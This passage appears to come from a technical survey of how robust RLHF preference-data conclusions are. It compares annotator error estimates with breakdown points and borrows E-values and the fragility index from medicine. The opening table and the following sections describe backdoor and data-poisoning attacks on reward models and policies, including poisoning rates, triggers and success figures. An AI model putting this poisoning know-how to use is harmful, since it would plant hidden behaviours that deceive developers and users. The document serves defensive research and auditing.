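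| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2024 | Stanford Human Preferences | FLAN-T5 3B | Added pairs | 1% (3,500) | Planted answer preferred in 90%, up from 65% | Reward model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2024 | Both of the above | FLAN-T5 11B | Added pairs and fine-tuning answers | 1% or 4.6% of pairs | Success in 18 of 24 cases | Policy, best-of-N |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | PKU-SafeRLHF-30k | LLaMA 7B | Labels | 0.3% (90) | Target answer outscored all others | Reward model |
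| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | PKU-SafeRLHF-30k | LLaMA 7B | Labels | 1% (300) | Target answer given 93% of the time | Policy, RLHF |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Llama 2 7B | Selected labels, with trigger | 0.5% (212) | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 | Policy, DPO |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Llama 2 7B | Random labels, with trigger | 4% (1,700) | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 | Policy, DPO |
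| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Mistral 7B | Selected labels | 25% (10,600) | As harmful as with 50% random flips | Policy, DPO |
| Fu and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF | 22 models | Preferred answers, with trigger | 3% | Target mentioned in 0.7% to 82% more answers | Policy, DPO |
| Wu and colleagues (BenchDoor) | 2026 | HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs on one topic | 10% | Planted view in 30% and 7% of answers | Policy, DPO |
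| Hu and colleagues | 2026 | FineWeb (web text) | Qwen3, 4B | Pretraining documents, with trigger | 0.1% | Worked within 32 tries on 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts | Policy, after all training |
| Hu and colleagues | 2026 | FineWeb (web text) | Qwen3, 4B | Pretraining documents, with trigger | 0.0005% (2,500) | Worked within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts | Policy, after all training |
| Lai and colleagues | 2026 | Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-8B | Added examples | Above 2% | Server contacted on about 20% of new prompts | Policy, after reinforcement learning |

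### Why a hidden trigger needs so few records

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to produce harmful behaviour with a trigger. Without a trigger, flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

The vote arithmetic from earlier predicts the result without a trigger quite well. A clean reward model agrees with about 73% of the labels in this dataset, so flipping only those labels produces a tie once about 23% of the dataset is flipped (73% − 50%). Random flips produce a tie at 50%. An attacker has to overcome every pair in the dataset because they all bear on whether harmless answers are better in general.

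With a trigger there is almost nothing to overcome, because no clean prompt contains it. Suppose a reward model has one weight $a$ for refusing and a second weight $b$ that applies only when the trigger is present. The score gap between a refusal and a compliant answer is $a$ on ordinary prompts and $a+b$ on triggered ones. Clean labels that split 300 to 100 give $a\approx\log 3\approx1.10$. Now add $k$ triggered pairs, all labelled in favour of compliance, and a small penalty $b^2/2$ on the second weight. Training settles where

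$$k\,\sigma(a+b)=-b .$$

The preference on triggered prompts reverses when $b$ falls below −1.10. At that point the left side is $k/2$, so the attacker needs $k/2>1.10$, or at least three pairs. Reversing the preference on ordinary prompts takes 101 flips.

A real network needs more than three examples because it has to learn to recognize the trigger and apply the rule to prompts it has never seen. The important quantity is how many clean records oppose the planted behaviour. A trigger reduces that number to zero, but it can also be small without a trigger, which explains why some attacks without one also have low thresholds. For example, few clean pairs in HH-RLHF mention Coca-Cola, and few labels in PKU-SafeRLHF bear on one particular answer.

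Thresholds for triggers therefore don't limit the breakdown point of a conclusion about ordinary prompts. Rando and Tramèr's reward model still picked the harmless answer in about 74% of ordinary test pairs after they corrupted 10% of the data. A developer who measures refusals on a normal probe set can't quote the 0.5% trigger threshold as an upper bound on the breakdown point of their conclusion, or treat a high breakdown point as evidence that there is no backdoor.

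### Count or fraction

Suppose the two-weight example had ten times as much clean data, with 3,000 refusal labels and 1,000 compliance labels. Reversing the ordinary preference would take 1,001 flips, still 25% of the labels. Reversing the preference on triggered prompts would still take three pairs, because $a$ is still 1.10.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Planting a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents at every model size. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so those documents made up a share of it about 43 times smaller. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned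 fine-tuning data.

If the number of poisoned pairs needed for a backdoor stays about the same as a preference dataset grows, a percentage threshold is misleading. The 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model were 0.5% of a small dataset. They would be 0.02% of a million pairs, but a developer relying on the 0.5% threshold would expect an attacker to need 5,000.

Preference data provide little evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records or their fraction, because none of the preference experiments in the table varied the size of the dataset while keeping the attack fixed. Baumgärtner and colleagues came closest. Stanford Human Preferences is about eight times as large as the part of HH-RLHF they used, but they added only 1.75 times as many poisoned pairs to it and got a similarly corrupted reward model. This suggests that the number matters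 more, but they didn't look for the minimum needed in either dataset, and the clean reward models had very different baselines. One of Rando and Tramèr's results suggests that the fraction matters more. Two epochs of policy training with 3% of prompts corrupted produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch with 5%, even though the trigger appeared more often in total. But the second epoch repeated the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how many different records an attacker needs.

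When poison has to override behaviour that the clean data teach, such as refusing dangerous requests in general, the fraction of poisoned data is a better guide than the number of poisoned examples. This is consistent with the theorem that the amount of poison needed to mislead offline RLHF grows with the dataset. Even for backdoors, the constant number of poisoned examples needed can vary a lot from one behaviour to another. Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, but their weaker trigger worked on only a tenth of prompts.

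### Why every threshold is an upper bound

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the breakdown point, and a better attack can lower it. RankPoison's failure at 1% therefore doesn't mean that 1% is safe, even for answer length.

Several papers report more effective versions of their own attacks that need no more poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed an eighth as many poisoned pairs when they stopped choosing the pairs at random. In PoisonBench, two attacks each corrupted 3% of pairs and differed only in the trigger phrase. One raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that mentioned Tesla by 5.6 percentage points, and the other raised it by 96.6. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two ways. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, one worked on 3.2% of prompts and the other on 92.7%. For reward models with fixed features, the minimum-cost program can sometimes reach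 the same result with fewer flips.

Wu and colleagues' policy gave the target answer 93% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, the lowest they tried in policy training, so the policy's threshold is below 1%. Their attack on the reward model still worked nearly 100% of the time after they applied several existing defences, so those defences didn't noticeably raise the reward model's threshold.

An upper bound for one model may not hold for another. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the pairs their method selected for three models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of the top 0.5%, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The 212 pairs that corrupted Llama 2 might therefore have little effect on Mistral.

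## Comparing the breakdown point with the errors already in the data

Researchers running poisoning experiments treat their starting data as clean, but real preference data contain errors before anyone attacks them. A breakdown point of 2% is alarming if 10% of the labels are wrong in the same direction, but reassuring if a careful audit finds that only 0.1% are wrong. A developer therefore needs to estimate the existing errors, especially those that could reverse the conclusion.

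### Agreement between annotators

The cheapest evidence is how often two people choose the same answer. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2=1-2e(1-e).$$

HH-RLHF reports that researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently and at the same rate, that rate would be 24.5%. If the researchers were never wrong, the annotators' error rate would be 37%. Agreement would also be 63% if nobody made any errors but 74% of the pairs were toss-ups, on which two people agree half the time.

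Many HH-RLHF pairs do seem to have no clearly better answer. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs the marks gave no reason to prefer either answer. Two answers with the same coarse marks can still differ in quality, but the answers were also often indistinguishable in manual checks.

Wenbin Wu found even lower agreement in the human study in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026). Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

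The study's main purpose was to test for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with its opposite. On four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. In 42 of the missed swaps the justification drew on the substituted answer, in 69 it drew on the answer the person had chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell.

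The result suggests that a software fault that swaps labels could easily get past annotators, even if they review their own work. However, the page showed only one answer, while many annotation tools keep both on screen. The 91% is also not an error rate, because participants made their choices before the swap, and failing to spot a substitution doesn't mean that the original choice was arbitrary. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many people remembered their reasons and just didn't object.

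### Asking the same person again

Repeating questions can separate slips from differences of opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the cost.

The formula above also applies to an annotator's self-agreement if their slips on the two occasions are independent. Self-agreement of 82% would mean a slip rate of 10%, and 500 repeated pairs would be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. If two people with this slip rate agree on 63% of pairs, they would agree on about 70% without any slips, and their views differ on the remaining 30%. Wu infers baseline noise of 10–15% from the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF. The two figures are consistent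 if people's views differ on roughly 25–30% of pairs, but the agreement rate alone doesn't imply that level of noise.

Having an annotator label the same item twice does not reveal mistakes they make both times. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will someone who has misread the guidelines on refusals.

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked how consistently people rated prompts in PluriHarms, where 100 people gave ratings from 0 (harmless) to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

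The main reported result is that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label of 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts together.

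The less consistent annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. The way they measure inconsistency could also explain the difference. They use how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons 90 counts as consistent, while someone who rates a bomb recipe 100 and a question about military history 5 counts as inconsistent and also has a lower average. The changed labels therefore show that the majority depends on who is asked, but not that the removed annotators were wrong.

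### Relabelling a sample

Expert relabelling comes closest to measuring mistakes directly. When Min, Lee and colleagues tested influence functions on HH-RLHF, their reviewers judged 13 of 100 random pairs to be mislabelled, which puts the error rate between about 8% and 21%. Reviewers can also be wrong, so two should judge each pair without seeing the existing label, and they should be able to answer "no clear difference".

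A random sample of the whole dataset contains too few pairs on a rare topic to give a good estimate of their error rate. If 4% of pairs concern dangerous requests, a sample of 100 contains about four of them. It is better to sample only from the relevant pairs, or to relabel all of them when there are only 400. The expert should also record whether each error favours refusing or complying, because the two have opposite effects on the conclusion.

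### Letting a model estimate the errors

A reward model can check every label, but its disagreement with a label can have several causes. Revel and colleagues found that a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Both this model and an earlier version that was not trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with the label in 18% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it. Some of the disputed labels are probably wrong, though the models may also share a bias.

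UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated other models' answers, gives similar figures. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with about 75% of the dataset's labels, while human agreement was 59–68%. Models trained without the pairs on which the reward model disagreed did better on almost all benchmarks. The dropped labels weren't necessarily wrong, since many of these pairs were near-ties, and removing near-ties might also help.

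Hölder-DPO, the robust version of DPO by Fujisawa and colleagues, produces an estimate of the mislabelled share as part of training. If the model gives a label the probability $p$, ordinary DPO weights the pair by $1-p$. Up to a constant, Hölder-DPO changes the weight to

$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 by default. A label with a probability of 5% then has less than 4% of the weight of a label at 50%. In ordinary DPO it would have nearly twice the weight.

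If flipped labels have almost no influence, training in effect fits only the clean share of the data, $1-\epsilon$. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scale factor $\xi$ to the model to absorb that share. Their formula for the best value simplifies to

$$\hat\xi=\frac{\overline{p}\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}},\qquad \hat\epsilon=1-\hat\xi,$$

where the bars denote averages over all pairs. Suppose the model gives 8,000 labels a probability of 1 and 2,000 a probability of 0. All three averages are 0.8, so $\hat\xi$ is 0.8 and the estimated error rate is 20%.

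The method assumes that a good model would give every mislabelled pair a probability near zero, which requires clean labels to be predictable. Suppose that nobody makes a mistake, but people split 75 to 25 on every pair. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give three quarters of the labels a probability of 0.75 and the rest 0.25, and the formula would give a contamination estimate of 15%. In practice the estimate would probably be higher. With $\gamma=2$ the weight is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so opposite labels on the same pair always have equal and opposite effects on the model, and the more common label drives its own probability towards 1. The estimate then rises to 25%, because every minority label is counted as an error.

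Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate for HH-RLHF is about 25%, the highest of the three public datasets they tried. Their examples of removed pairs suggest that much of this is ambiguity. In many of them, a model should refuse the request but both answers provide the information, so annotators had no good answer to choose. Removing the suspect pairs improved the results of every training method they tested, but as with UltraFeedback, that could happen even if the labels weren't wrong.

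The tests in which the researchers knew the true error rate used unusually predictable labels. One test used film reviews, from which they had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The estimate was accurate up to 20% flipped labels and then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%. Setting $\gamma=6$ raised that estimate to 41%, and $\gamma=8$ raised it to 44%, but a developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which setting to use. The estimates were nearly perfect on a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten low-quality preferred answers, which probably made the preferred answer easy to recognize by its style.

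The published figures for HH-RLHF range widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Evidence | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' judgment of 100 random pairs | 13% | Labels that reviewers considered wrong |
| Agreement of 63% | 0% to 37% | Depends on the share of toss-ups and on who is right |
| Wu's estimate | 10–15% | Noise inferred from the 63% |
| Reward model in *SEAL* | 26% | Labels that the reward model contradicts |
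| Hölder-DPO | about 25% | Labels that the model finds improbable, including honest dissent |

Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish dissent from carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classified posts and highlighted the words behind their decisions. On posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They apparently noticed the same things but drew the line in different places, and more care would not remove that kind of disagreement. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when the more helpful answer in UltraFeedback is the less safe one, a single label has to favour one value over the other, so the "correct" label depends on which value the developer puts first.

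### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

Software can also produce wrong labels, and these errors tend to share a pattern. In December 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, described a case in the dataset UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had written a critique and an overall score for each answer, and developers had used the scores to choose the preferred answers for training the chatbot Zephyr. Argilla's staff sorted the preferred answers by score, read some of those at the top, and found that some had the highest possible score, 10, alongside a strongly negative critique. They first found hundreds of such examples and later put the number at about 2,000.

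Before the dataset was repaired, Argilla replaced the overall scores with the average of GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. This changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts. Most of that change must have come from the switch to a different score, because the 2,000 faulty examples are only about 3% of a dataset with some 61,000 prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* attributes the change to the bug instead. A new preferred answer is also not necessarily a label flip, because UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt and the new winner may not have been in the old pair.

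Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new labels with Zephyr's recipe, so that only the preference data differed. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference within sampling error for 805 questions. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Randomly flipping half of all labels would have erased the preference signal, so the two scoring methods must have differed mostly on answers of similar quality.

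The conclusion that training on UltraFeedback makes a better chatbot therefore still held after half of the preferred answers changed. It also fits *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where training on labels from the averaged ratings raised a model's mean benchmark score from 56.8 to 61.0. A narrower conclusion, such as one about a single topic, could still have been wrong, because the fault gave top scores to some of the worst answers. If those answers had been concentrated in one topic, the effect would hardly have shown up on a general chat benchmark.

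### Which number to compare with which

A majority can survive random errors in 20% of labels even when flipping about 1% of them, chosen deliberately, would reverse it. Suppose people prefer refusals in 75% of cases, and 20% of all labels then flip at random. By the earlier formula for random flips, the expected share of the 400 relevant labels that favours refusing falls to 65%, or 260 to 140. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the majority is still more than six standard errors above one half. Yet 101 chosen flips, about 1% of the 10,000 pairs, would have reversed the original vote of 300 to 100, and 61 would reverse the new one.

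That comparison is wrong because only about 80 of the 2,000 flipped labels are among the relevant pairs. Of those, about 60 were changed from refusal to compliance and 20 from compliance to refusal. Correcting all 80 would widen the lead from 120 back to 200.

Whether label errors could have reversed the conclusion depends on the *net* number of errors in its favour. Let $f$ be the number of labels that wrongly favour refusing and $c$ the number that wrongly favour complying. Correcting them all changes the lead by $-2(f-c)$, so the vote of 260 to 140 is misleading only if $f-c$ is at least 61. Here it is $20-60=-40$. An audit can estimate $f-c$. If an expert relabels 100 of the 400 pairs and finds 12 labels that wrongly favour refusing and 3 that wrongly favour complying, the estimated net error is about 36 in 400, give or take 26. The true figure is probably below 61, but the range extends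 to 62, so relabelling the other 300 pairs would be needed to be sure.

The same test works with rates. Let $b$ be the chance that an annotator marks refusal when compliance is right, and $a$ the chance of the opposite mistake. Apart from sampling error, a majority for refusing is false only if $b-a$ is larger than the lead as a share of the labels. For a vote of 260 to 140, that lead is 30 percentage points. Errors equally likely in both directions give $b-a=0$, so they can produce a false majority only by chance.

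Errors shared by a group of annotators do more harm than scattered ones, but usually less than the worst case. In the earlier example, 20 annotators each chose refusal 15 times and compliance 5 times. If each has a 10% chance of always marking compliance instead, 7.5% of the labels are wrong on average. A reversal would be practically impossible if that many errors occurred independently across labels. When whole annotators go wrong, a reversal takes seven of them, and the probability of at least that many is about 0.2%. That figure assumes that annotators go wrong independently, and if one unclear guideline misleads them all, having more annotators doesn't help.

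The damage from a software fault depends on which labels it swaps. If a script swaps 500 of the labels on the 10,000 pairs, the error rate is 5% wherever those labels are. When they are scattered across the dataset, about 20 of the 400 relevant pairs are affected. When they are all in a single file that contains all 400, the vote changes from 300–100 in favour of refusing to 300–100 against.

An error estimate should therefore be compared with a breakdown point for the same records, the same unit and the same kind of corruption:

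| Suspected errors | What to estimate | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely in both directions | Slip rate on the relevant pairs | 50% for a vote, allowing for sampling error, or the random-flip curve for a trained model |
| Mistakes that favour one side | Net number of wrong labels on the relevant pairs | Worst-case number of flips |
| Unreliable or misinstructed annotators | Number of annotators affected | Breakdown point counted in annotators |
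| Software faults | Files, batches or score values affected | Breakdown point counted in those units |
| Deliberate attack | Number of records an attacker could control | Worst-case number of records in the whole dataset |

The comparison in the second row is cautious for a trained model, because real mistakes rarely fall on exactly the most influential pairs. If the net number of errors is below the true breakdown point, and not just below an upper bound on it, mistakes of this kind can't overturn the conclusion. If the number is above the breakdown point, the conclusion may still be right, but the developer should correct the wrong labels found in the audit and retrain.

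The flip rates on a random-flip curve don't include the errors already in the labels. If 20% of labels are wrong and a developer flips 10% of all labels at random, the total error rate is 26% rather than 30%, because some flips correct existing errors. The curve's value at 20% doesn't show how the original 20% has affected the model, because the curve's starting point already includes those errors.

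## What medicine learned from E-values and the fragility index

Medical researchers often suspect an error that they can't count, whereas a developer who suspects wrong labels can relabel a sample and count them. The researchers have two measures of how large the error would have to be to overturn a result. The E-value is for observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, and the fragility index is for randomized trials. Both became common in medical journals within a few years, so their history shows how authors use such numbers once they report them routinely.

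### How strong a confounder would have to be

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) discusses a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The investigators had adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If mothers who smoke breastfeed less, and smoke also harms their infants' lungs, smoking could account for part of the difference. Smoking would then be a confounder, a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome.

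A confounder that the study didn't measure can explain away the result only if its links to the treatment and to the outcome are strong enough. The E-value is the smallest strength that would do, taking both links to be equally strong and leaving aside everything the study has already adjusted for. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1 (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other), it is

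$$E=\mathrm{RR}+\sqrt{\mathrm{RR}\,(\mathrm{RR}-1)}.$$

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$, so a confounder associated with both treatment and outcome by a factor of 3.41 each could explain away the whole estimate. If the confidence interval starts at 1.2, the same formula applied to that limit gives 1.69, so a confounder with two associations of that size could move the interval to include "no effect". The analyst inverts a risk ratio below 1 before applying the formula.

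The formula comes from a bound on how much a confounder can inflate a risk ratio. Suppose smoking multiplies an infant's risk by 4 and is twice as common among mothers who use formula. If 40% of them smoke, compared with 20% of breastfeeding mothers, smoking alone makes the risk in the formula group $(1+3\times0.4)/(1+3\times0.2)\approx1.4$ times as high. With the same two factors, the worst case is that all the formula-feeding mothers smoke and half of the others do. The ratio is then $4/2.5=1.6$. In general, a confounder with factor $a$ for the outcome and $b$ for the treatment can inflate the risk ratio by at most

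$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves 2.4, so smoking of this strength couldn't explain the result. If $a$ and $b$ both equal $E$ and the bound equals RR, then $E^2/(2E-1)=\mathrm{RR}$, and solving for $E$ gives the formula above. The E-value for the infant deaths is 7.26, or 3.0 for the lower confidence limit of 1.8.

The two factors don't have to be equal. With a risk ratio of 2, a confounder that multiplies the risk of the outcome by only 2.5 could still explain the result, but it would have to be six times as common in the treated group.

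Statisticians also use the name "e-value" for a measure of evidence in hypothesis testing that is unrelated to confounders. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) interprets this measure as the wealth of a gambler betting against the null hypothesis.

VanderWeele and Ding proposed that every observational study of cause and effect report the E-value, for both the estimate and the confidence limit nearest to no effect, or use another sensitivity analysis. Older methods required investigators to choose the strength of a hypothetical confounder, and critics complained that investigators could choose values that made their results look robust. The E-value requires no such choice, and readers judge whether a confounder as strong as the E-value is plausible.

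They also argued that a p-value can't replace the E-value. In their examples, breastfeeding was associated with less childhood leukaemia (risk ratio 0.80, p below 0.001) and less ovarian cancer in mothers (odds ratio 0.5, p = 0.006). The leukaemia result has the smaller p-value, but its E-value is 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer. More data can make a p-value arbitrarily small, whereas the E-value is limited by the size of the effect. The share of records needed to reverse a sign behaves like the E-value, as the signal-to-noise formula for dropped records showed.

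### What authors did with the E-value

The E-value spread quickly. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* counted 711 citations of the 2017 paper by July 2020, and *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) counted 1,431 by September 2021.

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined the 87 papers published by the end of 2018 that cited the method and calculated E-values for their own data. Together, these papers reported 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main results, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

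The E-values seem to have had little effect on authors' judgments about confounding. The median E-value was 1.88 when authors thought confounding was likely to affect a result and 1.82 when they thought it unlikely. If they had relied on the E-values, the second median should have been clearly higher.

The survey also includes some evidence in favour of E-values. It matched 69 papers that used them with 69 from the same journals that did not, and 52 of the papers without E-values didn't mention unmeasured confounding. Authors who calculated an E-value at least had to raise the subject, although in 44 of the 69 E-value papers they concluded that confounding was unlikely to matter.

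VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) responded to the survey in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They pointed out that 33 of the 87 papers gave the E-value only for the estimate, which is always the more favorable of the two figures, and that only 34 named a specific confounder they had not accounted for. They also suspected selective reporting, because the E-values in the survey were somewhat larger than those another group had calculated across whole fields, including for papers that reported none. They expected it to continue until journals required some form of sensitivity analysis.

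They advised reporting the E-value for the confidence interval too, discussing which confounders the study might have missed, and comparing the E-value with measured associations. For example, an E-value of 3 is more reassuring in a study whose strongest known risk factor has a risk ratio of 1.5 with the outcome than in a field where risk ratios of 5 are common.

VanderWeele and Ding proposed no cut-off, writing that the 0.05 threshold for p-values had already done "enough mischief". Some users adopted one anyway. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* and *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* both wrongly explain the E-value as an "expected value" and give 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal effect. A risk ratio of 1.042 gives an E-value of 1.25, so a study that found a 5% increase in risk would pass.

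### Too optimistic and too pessimistic

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected that the E-value contains no information beyond the effect estimate, because the two are almost linearly related. The relationship is indeed close to linear, since for risk ratios of 2 or more the E-value is within 3% of $2\,\mathrm{RR}-0.5$. They also feared that automatic calculation would give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding.

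In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) accept that the E-value is only a transformation, but think the scale matters. Nobody would report the hundredth root of a risk ratio, although it contains the same information. They imagine two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence. But the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders of strength 1.49 are rarer. This defence of the scale is reasonable, but it depends on readers knowing which strengths are rare, and the survey suggests that most authors didn't check.

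Greenland's objection is more serious, because the E-value uses no information about how common a confounder is or how closely it is related to variables the study has already adjusted for. Sjölander and Greenland tested how much this matters with data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, used to study whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. Adjusting for all 14 recorded confounders gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the true value in their simulation. They then pretended that some of the 14 were unmeasured.

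With none of the 14 confounders measured, the risk ratio was 1.24 and the E-value 1.79, close to the values that authors in the survey had found reassuring. Together, the confounders were far stronger than that, with a factor of 9.9 for the treatment and 261 for the outcome. An analyst who knew those two factors would have concluded that the true risk ratio could be as low as 0.13, although the actual bias was only 7%. The factors are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of age, illness, occupation and so on, which hardly any patients have.

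An E-value of 1.79 can therefore lead an optimistic reader to underestimate how strong the combined confounders are, and a pessimistic reader, who realizes that they could easily be stronger than that, to overestimate the bias.

As a partial remedy, VanderWeele and colleagues had proposed imagining a confounder grouped into a few broad categories that still remove nearly all the bias. In one constructed example, the factors for a confounder with unlimited values were infinite and 55.6. With five categories they fell to 2.2 and 1.6, and the remaining bias was below 1%. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this works in principle but doubt that anyone can guess sensible strengths for imaginary categories of a variable nobody measured. They accept the E-value as a quick check when the concern is a single known confounder.

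Their criticism partly applies to worst-case breakdown points. The bound behind the E-value assumes the most harmful distribution of a confounder, just as a worst-case count assumes that errors fall on the most harmful labels.

### Counting patients

The fragility index is closer to a breakdown point, because it counts changed records. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues proposed it in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (2014) for trials with a yes-or-no outcome and a statistically significant result. The analyst takes the group with fewer events (such as deaths), changes one patient from "no event" to "event", recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test, and repeats this until the p-value is 0.05 or more. The fragility index is the number of patients changed. Because the procedure changes patients in only one group and one direction,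 the index is an upper bound on the smallest number of changes that would remove significance.

Suppose 1 of 100 treated patients dies, compared with 9 of 100 in the control group. The p-value is 0.018. One more death in the treated group raises it to 0.058, so the fragility index is 1.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2022) calculated the fragility index for trials on premature infants in *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022) did so for trials of children's surgery in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, and Suresh, Go and colleagues (2024) did so for head and neck cancer trials in *The fragility index*.

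| Survey | Trials | Median index | Trials that lost more patients than the index | Correlation with p-value | Correlation with sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues, general medicine | 399 | 8 | 53% | n/a | n/a |
| Li and colleagues, premature infants | 66 | 3 | 42% | −0.857 | 0.437 |
| Schröder and colleagues, children's surgery | 87 | 1.5 | n/a | −0.71 | 0.25 |
| Suresh and colleagues, head and neck cancer | 123 | 2 | 58%, including ties | −0.367 | 0.514 |

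Trials of heart failure treatments are an exception, with a median fragility index of 26. Khan, Fonarow and colleagues (2020) reversed the procedure in *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial*, using 167 trials that had found no significant effect. The median number of patients' outcomes that had to change to make the effect significant was 8.

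Most of these surveys compare the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, whose outcomes were not recorded. If a trial lost ten patients and its index is 3, the missing outcomes could in principle have removed the significance. This is a useful warning, but it considers only the worst case. Suppose each group lost ten patients and one patient in ten has an event. If the missing patients fared like the rest, each group would gain about one event, and the difference would hardly change. The comparison is worrying only if patients dropped out for reasons related to both the treatment and the outcome. Similarly, the net number of wrong labels in one direction matters more than the total.

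In the head and neck survey, 42 of the 123 trials had an index of 0. Their published results were significant, but Fisher's test on the same data found no significant result. Most had presumably used a different test. An index of 0 therefore shows that two tests disagree, not how many patients' outcomes would have to change for the result to lose significance. A breakdown point has the same weakness if the person calculating it uses a different training recipe or verdict from the original.

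### Is the index a p-value in other units?

Schröder and colleagues recommend against using the fragility index at all, both because it correlates strongly with the p-value and because of how trials are planned. Investigators choose a sample just large enough to detect the smallest worthwhile difference, since enrolling more patients costs money and exposes more people to the worse treatment. The resulting p-values are usually not very small, so nearly every well-planned trial counts as fragile.

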